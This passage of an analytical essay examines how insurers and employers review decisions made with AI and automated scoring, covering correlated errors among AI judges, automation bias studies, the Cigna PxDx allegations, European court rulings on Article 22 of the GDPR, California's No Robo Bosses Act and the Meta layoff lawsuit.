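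Xu then showed the same models the same evidence in a new session and asked only whether it contained material support for both sides. Two of the models answered reliably enough to use. They said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had earlier taken a side, so they could detect the conflict but had not acted on it. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels for conflicting claims, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, the result favours asking about the evidence separately, before asking for a verdict.

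A new session on its own may not help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. The model did about as well reviewing them in a new session as in the session where it had written the work. The best pair of reviews, one by the original model in a new session and one by a different model, found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two new-session reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the other model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so that model's greater ability may explain part of the gain.

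### Different models, similar mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so buying a second model from another company does not guarantee independent mistakes. In one of the datasets that Kim and colleagues studied, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

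Researchers usually express this overlap as a correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, measured 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

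n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. No number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

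In the fraud example, if the errors of the two checks have correlation r, the second check confirms a wrong flag with probability 0.05 + 0.95r and a correct flag with probability 0.90 + 0.10r. This assumes that r is the same for honest and false claims.

| Correlation of errors | Where researchers measured it | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
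| 0 | Assumed: unrelated errors | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| 0.07 | Leading models paired with small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 163 | 57 | 74% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 169 | 206 | 45% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 172 | 285 | 38% |
| 1 | Assumed: identical errors | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The correlations come from other tasks, so the last column is only a rough guide to what an insurer could expect. The table also assumes that both checks are equally accurate, but the small open models in the second row made far more mistakes than the leading ones. Even so, wrong flags could still outnumber correct ones after a second model from a different company checks them.

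People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. A human reviewer may therefore add more than a second model would, provided the reviewer doesn't simply follow the first model's recommendation.

### Five degrees of separation

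An operator can separate the two jobs in five ways. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest protection against a financial conflict.

| What is separate | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The monitoring label colouring the reviewer's first reading of the file | The same misreading of the raw data, if the same model reads it again |
| Models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that both models make, and one company setting both thresholds |
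| Teams | Investigators defending their own findings | A shared boss and a shared budget |
| Organisations | Direct orders, and promotion as a reward for denials | Fees and contracts that depend on the result |
| Paymasters | Any gain to the judge from finding fault | Honest mistakes and missing evidence |

The order would be different for honest mistakes. A judge with no stake in Ruth's claim would still get it wrong if the file contained only the trip record, while a reviewer at her own insurer might get it right after speaking to her passenger. An operator that wants to protect against both bias and honest mistakes needs a judge who is paid by someone else and evidence from a separate source.

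A separate organisation can still gain financially from refusals, as Medicare's WISeR contractors do. A flat fee removes that incentive, though not necessarily the whole conflict. If the insurer chooses the reviewing firm and can drop it, a firm that often sides with customers may worry about losing the contract. To remove that pressure, the insurer would also have to give up choosing the reviewer, for example by letting a regulator assign cases at random.

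The British ombudsman service that heard the cases of Mr L and Mr O comes close to this. Insurers pay for it, but they can't choose a different ombudsman, and it has traditionally charged them the same case fee whoever wins.

Companies with no common owner can also reach the same wrong result. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. Similarly, a driver whom one insurer's model wrongly marks as risky could have trouble finding another insurer.

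### Splitting the software

Programmers can build some separation into the software. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes a design in which a language model reads each source separately and fills in four fields: what the source suggests, how reliable it is, why, and where it came from. A fixed formula then combines these entries into a decision, which may be that the evidence is too weak for any conclusion. Anyone who disputes the result can find and correct the entry responsible without rereading the rest.

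The formula has to count sources that found nothing as well as those that found something. Suppose 20% of drivers in some type of crash were handling their phones. Each source of evidence reports phone use for 90% of those drivers and, wrongly, for 20% of the others. If two out of three sources report phone use, the probability that the driver was handling a phone is about 39%. If two out of six report it, the probability is about 0.1%, because the other four found nothing. A rule that acts on any two reports treats these drivers alike. The same flaw would hurt anyone an operator monitors continuously, since more records create more chances of a false report.

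The figures assume that the sources err independently, but two readings from one phone's sensors would not. Wu suggests giving less weight to sources with a common origin. The design has been tested on only 33 cases from a company's records, in which the system had to identify the reasons for an outcome. When the model read each source with only the earlier ones as context, 82% of the reasons it gave were correct, compared with 65% when it read everything at once. But it found only 46% of the true reasons, compared with 61%. The test also used a simpler rule for combining the entries than the one Wu recommends.

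Xu tried another split, in which one component proposes a verdict and another decides whether to release it. The second component blocked the verdict if a separate analysis found conflicting evidence or if the models' confidence was low. This did only slightly better than blocking on low confidence alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. Splitting a program in two makes its steps easier to inspect, but these experiments don't show that it makes the decisions much more accurate.

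A simpler rule is to leave every rejection to a person. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for ranking households that need humanitarian aid. The system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Metromile's AVA followed a similar rule, approving claims automatically and sending doubtful ones to staff. The rule is easy to audit because every refusal needs a person's name on it.

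A queue can still amount to a refusal. If the aid runs out before staff reach the bottom of the list, the ranking determines who goes without. An insurance claim that waits for months because the software marked it as suspicious has, in effect, also been refused. An insurer could prevent this by paying any claim that nobody has reviewed by a set deadline. Nowak had trained the model only on invented data, so it is unknown how the queue would work in practice.

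Somebody also has to control the evidence. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes separate roles for running a system, recording what it does and auditing the records. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record is true or that the file is complete. To test completeness, Brömme divides the number of required records on file by the number that should exist. The number that should exist has to come from an independent list, because otherwise a missing record would be left out of both counts. For a car crash, the list might include both drivers' statements, photographs of the damage and any video. An insurer that kept only the trip record would then have a visibly incomplete file. The proposal is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it.

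### Internal walls in the law

American law treats separation inside an organisation as a useful but incomplete safeguard. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), MetLife both decided claims under a disability plan for Sears employees and paid the ones it approved. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a heart condition, received benefits for two years. MetLife also directed her to a law firm, which helped her convince the Social Security Administration that she could not work. MetLife received three quarters of her backdated Social Security payment, then concluded that she could do a desk job and stopped paying her benefits.

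The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling in Glenn's favour. Justice Breyer wrote that a company that both evaluates and pays claims has a conflict of interest. MetLife argued that competition gives insurers a reason to be accurate. Breyer replied that an employer buys this insurance for other people and may care more about a low price than about careful decisions.

Under Glenn, a judge reviewing a denial of benefits weighs the conflict with everything else. It can settle a close case, but it does not by itself make the denial invalid. It counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer keeps claims staff apart from people concerned with its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. Chief Justice Roberts would have considered the conflict only where there was evidence that it had influenced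 the denial. Such evidence is hard for a patient to get, which is a good reason to prefer Breyer's approach.

The Court was also troubled that MetLife had emphasised one medical report that favoured a denial, played down others, and not given its own independent experts all the relevant material. Outside experts offer little protection if the insurer chooses what they read. Ruth's insurer could likewise hire an impartial engineer but send them only the trip record.

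The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has a stricter rule for federal agencies. In formal hearings, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. The official who hears the case may not work under the investigators or discuss disputed facts privately with anyone. The Act exempts some licensing and rate cases. It also exempts the heads of the agency, who can therefore both investigate and judge, as the medical board did in *Withrow v. Larkin*.

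The Act's rule would suit an insurer well, even though it doesn't apply to one. It lets investigators share what they know, as long as the other side can hear and answer it. The team that runs Ruth's app could explain the trip record in a written statement that she also receives, but it could not advise the claims handler in private. If software produced the label "distracted", the statement would include the label and the readings behind it. *Glenn*, by contrast, gives an insurer an incentive to build internal walls but doesn't require them, and a court examines them only if a patient sues.

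### Lost information, delay and cost

Separation can keep useful information from the judge, because the first finding is often right. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, seeing the note also led one model to correct 30% of the verdicts it had got wrong without it. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. For a denied claim this may be worthwhile, since the instruction protects correct verdicts and a customer can't easily undo a wrong one. Sequential unmasking avoids most of the loss by giving the judge the information later.

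Some facts also make sense only together. A phone that moves before the brakes go on suggests something different from one that moves just after, and reviewers who see only the phone data or only the brake data could miss this. Wu accepts that reading sources separately loses some of the reasoning that connects them, and recommends separate reading only where sources vary in number and reliability, where the operator has to explain its decisions, and where a wrong answer is worse than none. Disputed claims usually meet these conditions. One reader can handle a claim that doesn't, such as one for a cracked windscreen with a single clear photograph.

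Delay hurts the customer more than the insurer, because Ruth needs her car repaired while the insurer keeps the money. Using separate organisations can lengthen the delay, as the unanswered requests in WISeR suggest. The insurer could limit the harm by paying the undisputed part at once. In Ruth's case that is $10,000, so the second reviewer would hold up only the other $10,000.

The direct cost looks modest if only flagged claims get a second check. At the $100 per claim assumed earlier, an independent second check clears about 465 honest people, at a cost of roughly $144 each. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second check clears only about 205, at roughly $327 each. Each of those people has a $1,000 claim, so for them even the weaker check is worth buying.

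The $67,000 is the smaller expense for the insurer. If it would otherwise have refused all 670 claims, the independent check also makes it pay up to $465,500 to honest customers, some of whom would never have challenged a refusal. A better check costs the insurer more because more honest customers get paid. An insurer may therefore prefer a second reviewer that nearly always agrees with the first, unless a regulator measures how often the two disagree and which one is right.

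## What human review adds

A claims handler can phone Ruth's passenger, which no model reading the trip record can do. That is the best reason to have a person review a monitoring label before it leads to an adverse decision, and many operators say they already do this. How much the reviewer adds depends on the conditions of the job.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to investigate each claim. If one handler has to review the 670 flagged claims from the fraud example in a month of 160 working hours, she has about 14 minutes for each. If calling the customer, finding a witness and studying the photographs takes an hour per claim, she can investigate 160 claims and has no time for the other 510.

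A human reviewer also needs the authority to stop the process. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error. It cut off his access to the office and his workstation, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company fixed the problem. The developer, Ibrahim Diallo, told the BBC in 2018 that his managers wanted him to stay but couldn't stop the system.

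Evidence from outside the system matters at least as much. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up records themselves, so they had some basis for doubting the score.

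Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the software without extra work or harm to their standing. A reviewer is discouraged from correcting it if she can agree with one click but has to justify every disagreement in writing, or if her manager ranks handlers by how little they pay out. She may also be blamed when the software is wrong. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone".

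### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency of human reviewers to accept what a machine recommends. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

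| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If an insurer's reviewers behaved like the inexperienced radiologists, they would confirm about 80% of both the correct and the wrong fraud flags, so the share of confirmed flags that are correct would stay at 27%. Reviewers like the most experienced group would raise it to about 36%, still far below the 87% from a second check with unrelated errors. These figures are only a rough guide because radiologists choose among several categories, whereas a fraud flag is a yes or a no.

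Training doesn't reliably prevent people from being misled by an AI's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got sound advice.

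Showing reviewers the machine's reasons may not help much either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case descriptions. Without a model's help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions, and by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, even though some of those parts had nothing to do with the disease.

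People can become less accurate at reviewing an AI's output when the AI improves. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI. An insurer that improves its detector could therefore lose some of the benefit, because its claims handlers may check less carefully when they rarely see mistakes.

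People don't always defer to machines, though. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, in which people chose which teacher's contract not to renew. The participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This counts against the idea that people defer more to software than to human experts, but they may still rely too heavily on both.

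Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI alone. For a handler, that probably means cases in which she has information the software doesn't.

The timing of the AI's advice matters too. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading of an image before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. An insurer that wants fewer wrongful denials might accept that reviewers will reject some correct advice, especially if a disagreement sends the claim to a second person.

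Michigan's fraud findings provide rare evidence of how human review works in practice. Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those MiDAS made alone, but the state still had to reverse almost half of the first batch of staff-involved findings it reviewed.

### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns medical claims, not monitored behaviour. Cigna's PxDx software flags claims for procedures that the company considers unjustified by the patient's diagnosis, and a Cigna doctor then signs off the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 25,000 hours in total instead of about 100.

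A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he and his colleagues would "click and submit" denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files. Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that matches codes and involves no AI. It said the software covers common, low-cost procedures and leads to automatic payment of most claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Cigna added that the review never denies anyone care because it comes after the treatment. That is true, but the patient can still get the bill. A better defence is that spotting a mismatch between two codes may not require much medical judgement, but then it is hard to see what the doctor's signature adds.

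Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the joint scheduling report in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (2025), they describe mass denials "without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients revise and refile them. Drozd also held that three of the six named plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna had submitted an affidavit on this question from Julie Kessel, one of its doctors. Patients can't easily tell which process produced a denial, so they may learn only after suing that they blamed the wrong one.

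The case has not reached trial, and no court has decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. According to a joint stipulation of 24 August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to question its witnesses only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions only where a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. An operator could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. SmarterArticles traces the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement to Ben Wagner, who warned in 2019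 that rules for fully automated decisions would not cover it.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether Uber's human review was more than a formality. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal because its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist risk team had investigated, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not accept it, because Uber had not shown what its staff contributed or how qualified they were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

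On the same day, the court ruled in a case drivers brought against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola gave drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles and used them when allocating work. The court treated this as automated decision-making that Ola had to explain to the drivers. The Ola ruling applies to an earlier stage than the Uber ruling, since a driver with a low score can lose work long before anyone closes an account.

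The EU Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused her credit. The agency argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the dispute, banks almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the person would have no effective remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

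In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl reads the ruling as covering cases where a human relies strongly on an automated output. On that reading, a European insurer could not avoid Article 22 just by having a handler approve the label "distracted". A data broker that sold driving scores might also be making the decision itself, if insurers nearly always followed the scores. The judges did not define how strong the reliance must be, so a company could argue that its staff depart from the score often enough to be outside the rule. To test that argument, a court would need to know how often they depart from it.

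### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the act, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but may rely *primarily* on one if a human corroborates the result. This is narrower than the summary in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), which described the act as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

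*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state bans relying solely on software for these decisions. The Act covers software that reduces data to a score, classification or recommendation, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

For a combined system, *corroboration* means support for a finding from evidence other than the output under review. Earlier versions of the bill came close to requiring this by directing the employer to have a human reviewer "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces with the earlier drafts, instead lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output." The law also lists outside evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews,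 but makes its use optional.

Legislators last amended California's SB 947 on 21 August, ten days before its final passage (LegiScan, *CA SB947*, 2026). Those amendments made several other changes, but legislators had already removed workers' right to sue from the bill in June.

| | Text of 4 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Independent investigation | Corroboration, if necessary with the system's own data |
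| People covered | Workers, including independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and closing a worker's account | Discipline and dismissal |
| Data the person can request | A copy of up to 12 months of their data, with the system's output and any supporting evidence | A description of their own data |
| Who can enforce it | Labor Commissioner (who must), public prosecutors and workers | Labor Commissioner (who may) and public prosecutors |

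Replacing an independent investigation with a check of the log matters most when the log leaves out relevant facts. Suppose a conveyor jams and a warehouse log records a 34-minute gap between a worker's scans. A reviewer who opens the log can confirm the gap's length and catch an arithmetic mistake or a gap the software assigned to the wrong person. But the log doesn't show that the conveyor jammed, so in cases like this she will make the same mistake as the software. An independent investigation would have required her to ask the worker or the supervisor.

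The change is less serious when the system records richer data. Footage from a delivery van may show that another car cut in, although the software recorded only that the van was following too closely. Ruth's raw sensor readings might show that her phone began to move only after she braked. In both cases a reviewer could correct the mistake using the system's own data, provided she looked at the footage or readings and not just the labels.

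The enacted wording may not require even that. If one program labels gaps as idle and a second recommends dismissal based on those labels, the labels are arguably data "used to produce" the recommendation. A manager could then use the first program's output to support the second's. Courts may reject this reading, since the Act also forbids using an output that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". But a reviewer can't find a record incomplete unless she knows or suspects that something is missing.

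Some advice to employers is stricter than the law and will lead to better reviews if they follow it. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) says the reviewer must use "information outside the system". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) correctly says that the reviewer may use the system's data instead, but then suggests that a manager will need to go through evaluations, files and interviews.

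The bill's promotion also changed. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February, his office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. The promise in the release at its passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, was only "verification".

#### Notice, proof and penalties

An employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision must tell the employee so in a separate, plain-language notice when it announces the decision. In the notice, the employer must state that a human corroborated the software's output, name a contact for questions, and mention the employee's right to a "meaningful, objective description" of their data and the ban on retaliation.

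The Act doesn't define "primarily", and the employer is the first to judge whether it applies. If the employer concludes that a manager's opinion counted for more than the score, it sends no notice, and the employee may never learn that there was a score. An employer could sincerely take this position, as Meta did when it said that managers had made its layoff decisions.

The rule on burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once an official has shown that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the Act. This is sensible because the employer has the records and the employee doesn't. But the rule's wording is a little careless. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the legislators struck deactivation from the rest of the Act. It does not mention termination,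 so an employer's lawyer may argue that the rule doesn't cover dismissals.

SmarterArticles quotes the law professor Robin Feldman: "workers can't sue. Only the government can enforce the laws." The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation costs an employer $200 in staff time, and the penalty is the only consequence of skipping it, the employer saves money by skipping it unless the state catches more than two violations in five. The real risk is somewhat higher because a single dismissal could involve more than one violation, prosecutors can seek punitive damages, and CDF Labor Law notes that the Labor Commissioner may order reinstatement. The labour committee analysed a version of the bill that required the commissioner to enforce it, and estimated that it would likely cost the state's labour department at least millions of dollars a year.

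The narrowing from workers to employees leaves out most app-based drivers, whom California generally treats as contractors. The Act would not protect a Californian driver in the position of the Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case. Uber and Lyft had registered opposition to the broader version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). A union contract can also waive the Act if it provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

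#### Supporters and opponents

Supporters, led by the state's union federation, argued that employers already let software make decisions about people's livelihoods. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial résumé-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for major decisions about workers and 12% of all managers surveyed let it decide alone. The survey is weak evidence for this claim, but Diallo's dismissal shows that at least some employers had systems that nobody could stop. After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) said the Act bans firing by AI "without human oversight and corroborating data". That is accurate, though the corroborating data need not be new.

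Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill regulated even low-risk tools and would expose the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits. They also said it could discourage companies from developing software that reduces bias in decisions. This last point has some weight, because a manager using her own judgement may treat two workers with the same record differently. The objection about lawsuits is weaker now that employees can't sue. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber also objected to the compliance costs and potential penalties.

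Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected to its required notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to its limits on using customer ratings. McNerney's new bill dropped the requirement to tell workers about the software in advance. That answered Newsom's objection to the notices, but it also means a worker can't start collecting evidence, such as a note about a jammed conveyor, until after the employer has decided.

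### Europe's rules for platforms and high-risk AI

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects almost exactly the people California left out. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, and its rules on automated management apply to the self-employed as well as employees. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account or end a contract. Adams-Prassl points out that traditional workers do not get the same protection, so the directive does not cover an Amazon warehouse worker in France.

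The directive is more specific than SB 947 about the reviewer's working conditions. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A driver can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must normally answer within two weeks. These rules also go some way towards guaranteeing reviewers enough time, but they do not require reviewers to look at evidence from outside the system.

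EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce it against a platform until their parliament acts. They can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

The EU's AI Act applies to employers more widely. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers, allocate tasks based on their behaviour, or decide on promotion and dismissal. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Employers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

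These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed delaying them until 2 December 2027 for employment and insurance systems. On that timetable, California's Act takes effect five months before the EU duties.

Adams-Prassl argues that the AI Act, as a product safety law, gives individuals no meaningful rights, and that some workplace software falls outside its definition of AI. A program that only counts the minutes between scans and applies a limit set by a manager might be an example.

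In insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers only software that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover, not car insurance or any claims handling. If Ruth lived in the EU, her insurer could let a model assign her half the fault without taking on any of the high-risk duties. Her best argument would come from the GDPR, because a handler who approved the label without calling her passenger would look much like Uber's risk team.

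## Notice, access to evidence and appeal

To compare her claims handler to Uber's risk team, Ruth would need to know that software had labelled her distracted. But the letter offering her $10,000 might state only that the insurer considers her half at fault.

*Contestability* is the practical ability to learn of a decision, see its evidence, challenge it and have it changed. Ruth would have to find out that software played a part, get her trip record, spot the mistake in it, reach someone who can reverse the finding, and recover her money. Some people give up or fail at each step. If 70% of wronged customers got through each of the five steps, only 17% would reach the end. If half got through each step, only 3% would. That final share is q in the denial formula, so every obstacle makes refusing a valid claim more profitable.

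### Learning that software was used

Many people never challenge a decision made with software because nobody has to tell them the software was used. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a few US states, such as Utah, require health insurers to tell patients if they use AI to review treatment. But most workers with health insurance from their employer are in self-funded plans, which federal law exempts from most state insurance rules. Under California's SB 947, employees will get a notice only if their employer concludes that it relied primarily on software.

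Someone who suspects that software was involved then has to prove it, as 26 Meta employees found in July 2026. Meta had announced in April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. All 26 were on the layoff list, had taken protected leave, and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. They sued in a federal court in California, alleging that Meta had used keystroke and activity monitoring, dashboards of how much each employee used AI, and performance rankings that an algorithm helped produce to help choose whom to lay off. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...*, adds that the alleged productivity score drew on screen content, emails and browser history.

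The employees say that people on leave could not earn many of these scores. Suppose a woman takes three months off in a six-month period and works at the same pace as her colleagues the rest of the time. A ranking by total output would put her last because she produced half as much as they did, even though her output per day worked was the same. Software could repeat this mistake across 8,000 layoffs, though a manager with a spreadsheet could make it too.

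Meta told the Associated Press that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). One of its human resources directors said in a sworn declaration that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using "documented, neutral criteria", according to *Wave of the Future* (2026). Meta also denied choosing people by how much they used AI. These statements could all be true even if monitoring influenced the layoffs. A total of someone's output is documented and looks neutral, and a manager who relies on a ranking of those totals has still made the decision. To find out whether monitoring played a part, the employees would need to know what the criteria were and where the data for each came from.

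On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he saw "serious questions going to the merits", but found that money could later make up for most of the harms the employees feared. He also thought they lacked evidence that Meta had used AI to choose them, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Since they could not rebut Meta's account, he said, he had to accept it for now. But he ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four employees whose visas it sponsored, because they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

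The employees then asked for a longer-lasting order. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said he would probably refuse that too, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). No later ruling on the request appears to have been reported.

The employees had signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. They went to court only for a temporary order, which the agreements allow. According to MLex's summary of a filing, Meta argued that the employees could get everything they wanted in the individual arbitrations they had already begun. Orrick pointed out that in arbitration they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

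Arbitration suits this dispute badly. Companies say it is faster and cheaper than court, and that may well be true for a dispute about one person's unpaid overtime. But to show that a ranking penalised leave, an employee has to compare many people who took leave with many who didn't, and each of the 26 must bring a separate case. The proceedings are also confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner that an employee who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* notes that California's employment rules forbid automated decision systems that have a discriminatory effect on grounds of disability or sex. An employee who relies on those rules still has to show that the employer used such a system.

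### Getting the record

In the United States, the strongest right to see and correct a driving record comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also underlies the main claim against Arity. An insurer that charges more because of a report from an outside agency must tell the customer and name the agency. The customer can then get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. The agency must investigate at no charge, normally within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify. An employer must give the person a copy of such a report before acting on it.

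This right can work well. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in March 2024 that the price of insurance for Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt near Seattle, rose by 21% in 2022. An insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor. Dahl requested the report and received 258 pages listing 640 trips he or his wife had made over six months, with every instance of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration.

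Even with the record, Dahl had little to dispute. If his car did brake hard, the agency can confirm the entry with GM, even if he braked because a child had run into the road. The Illinois ruling that a technically correct report can still be misleading may eventually help drivers like him.

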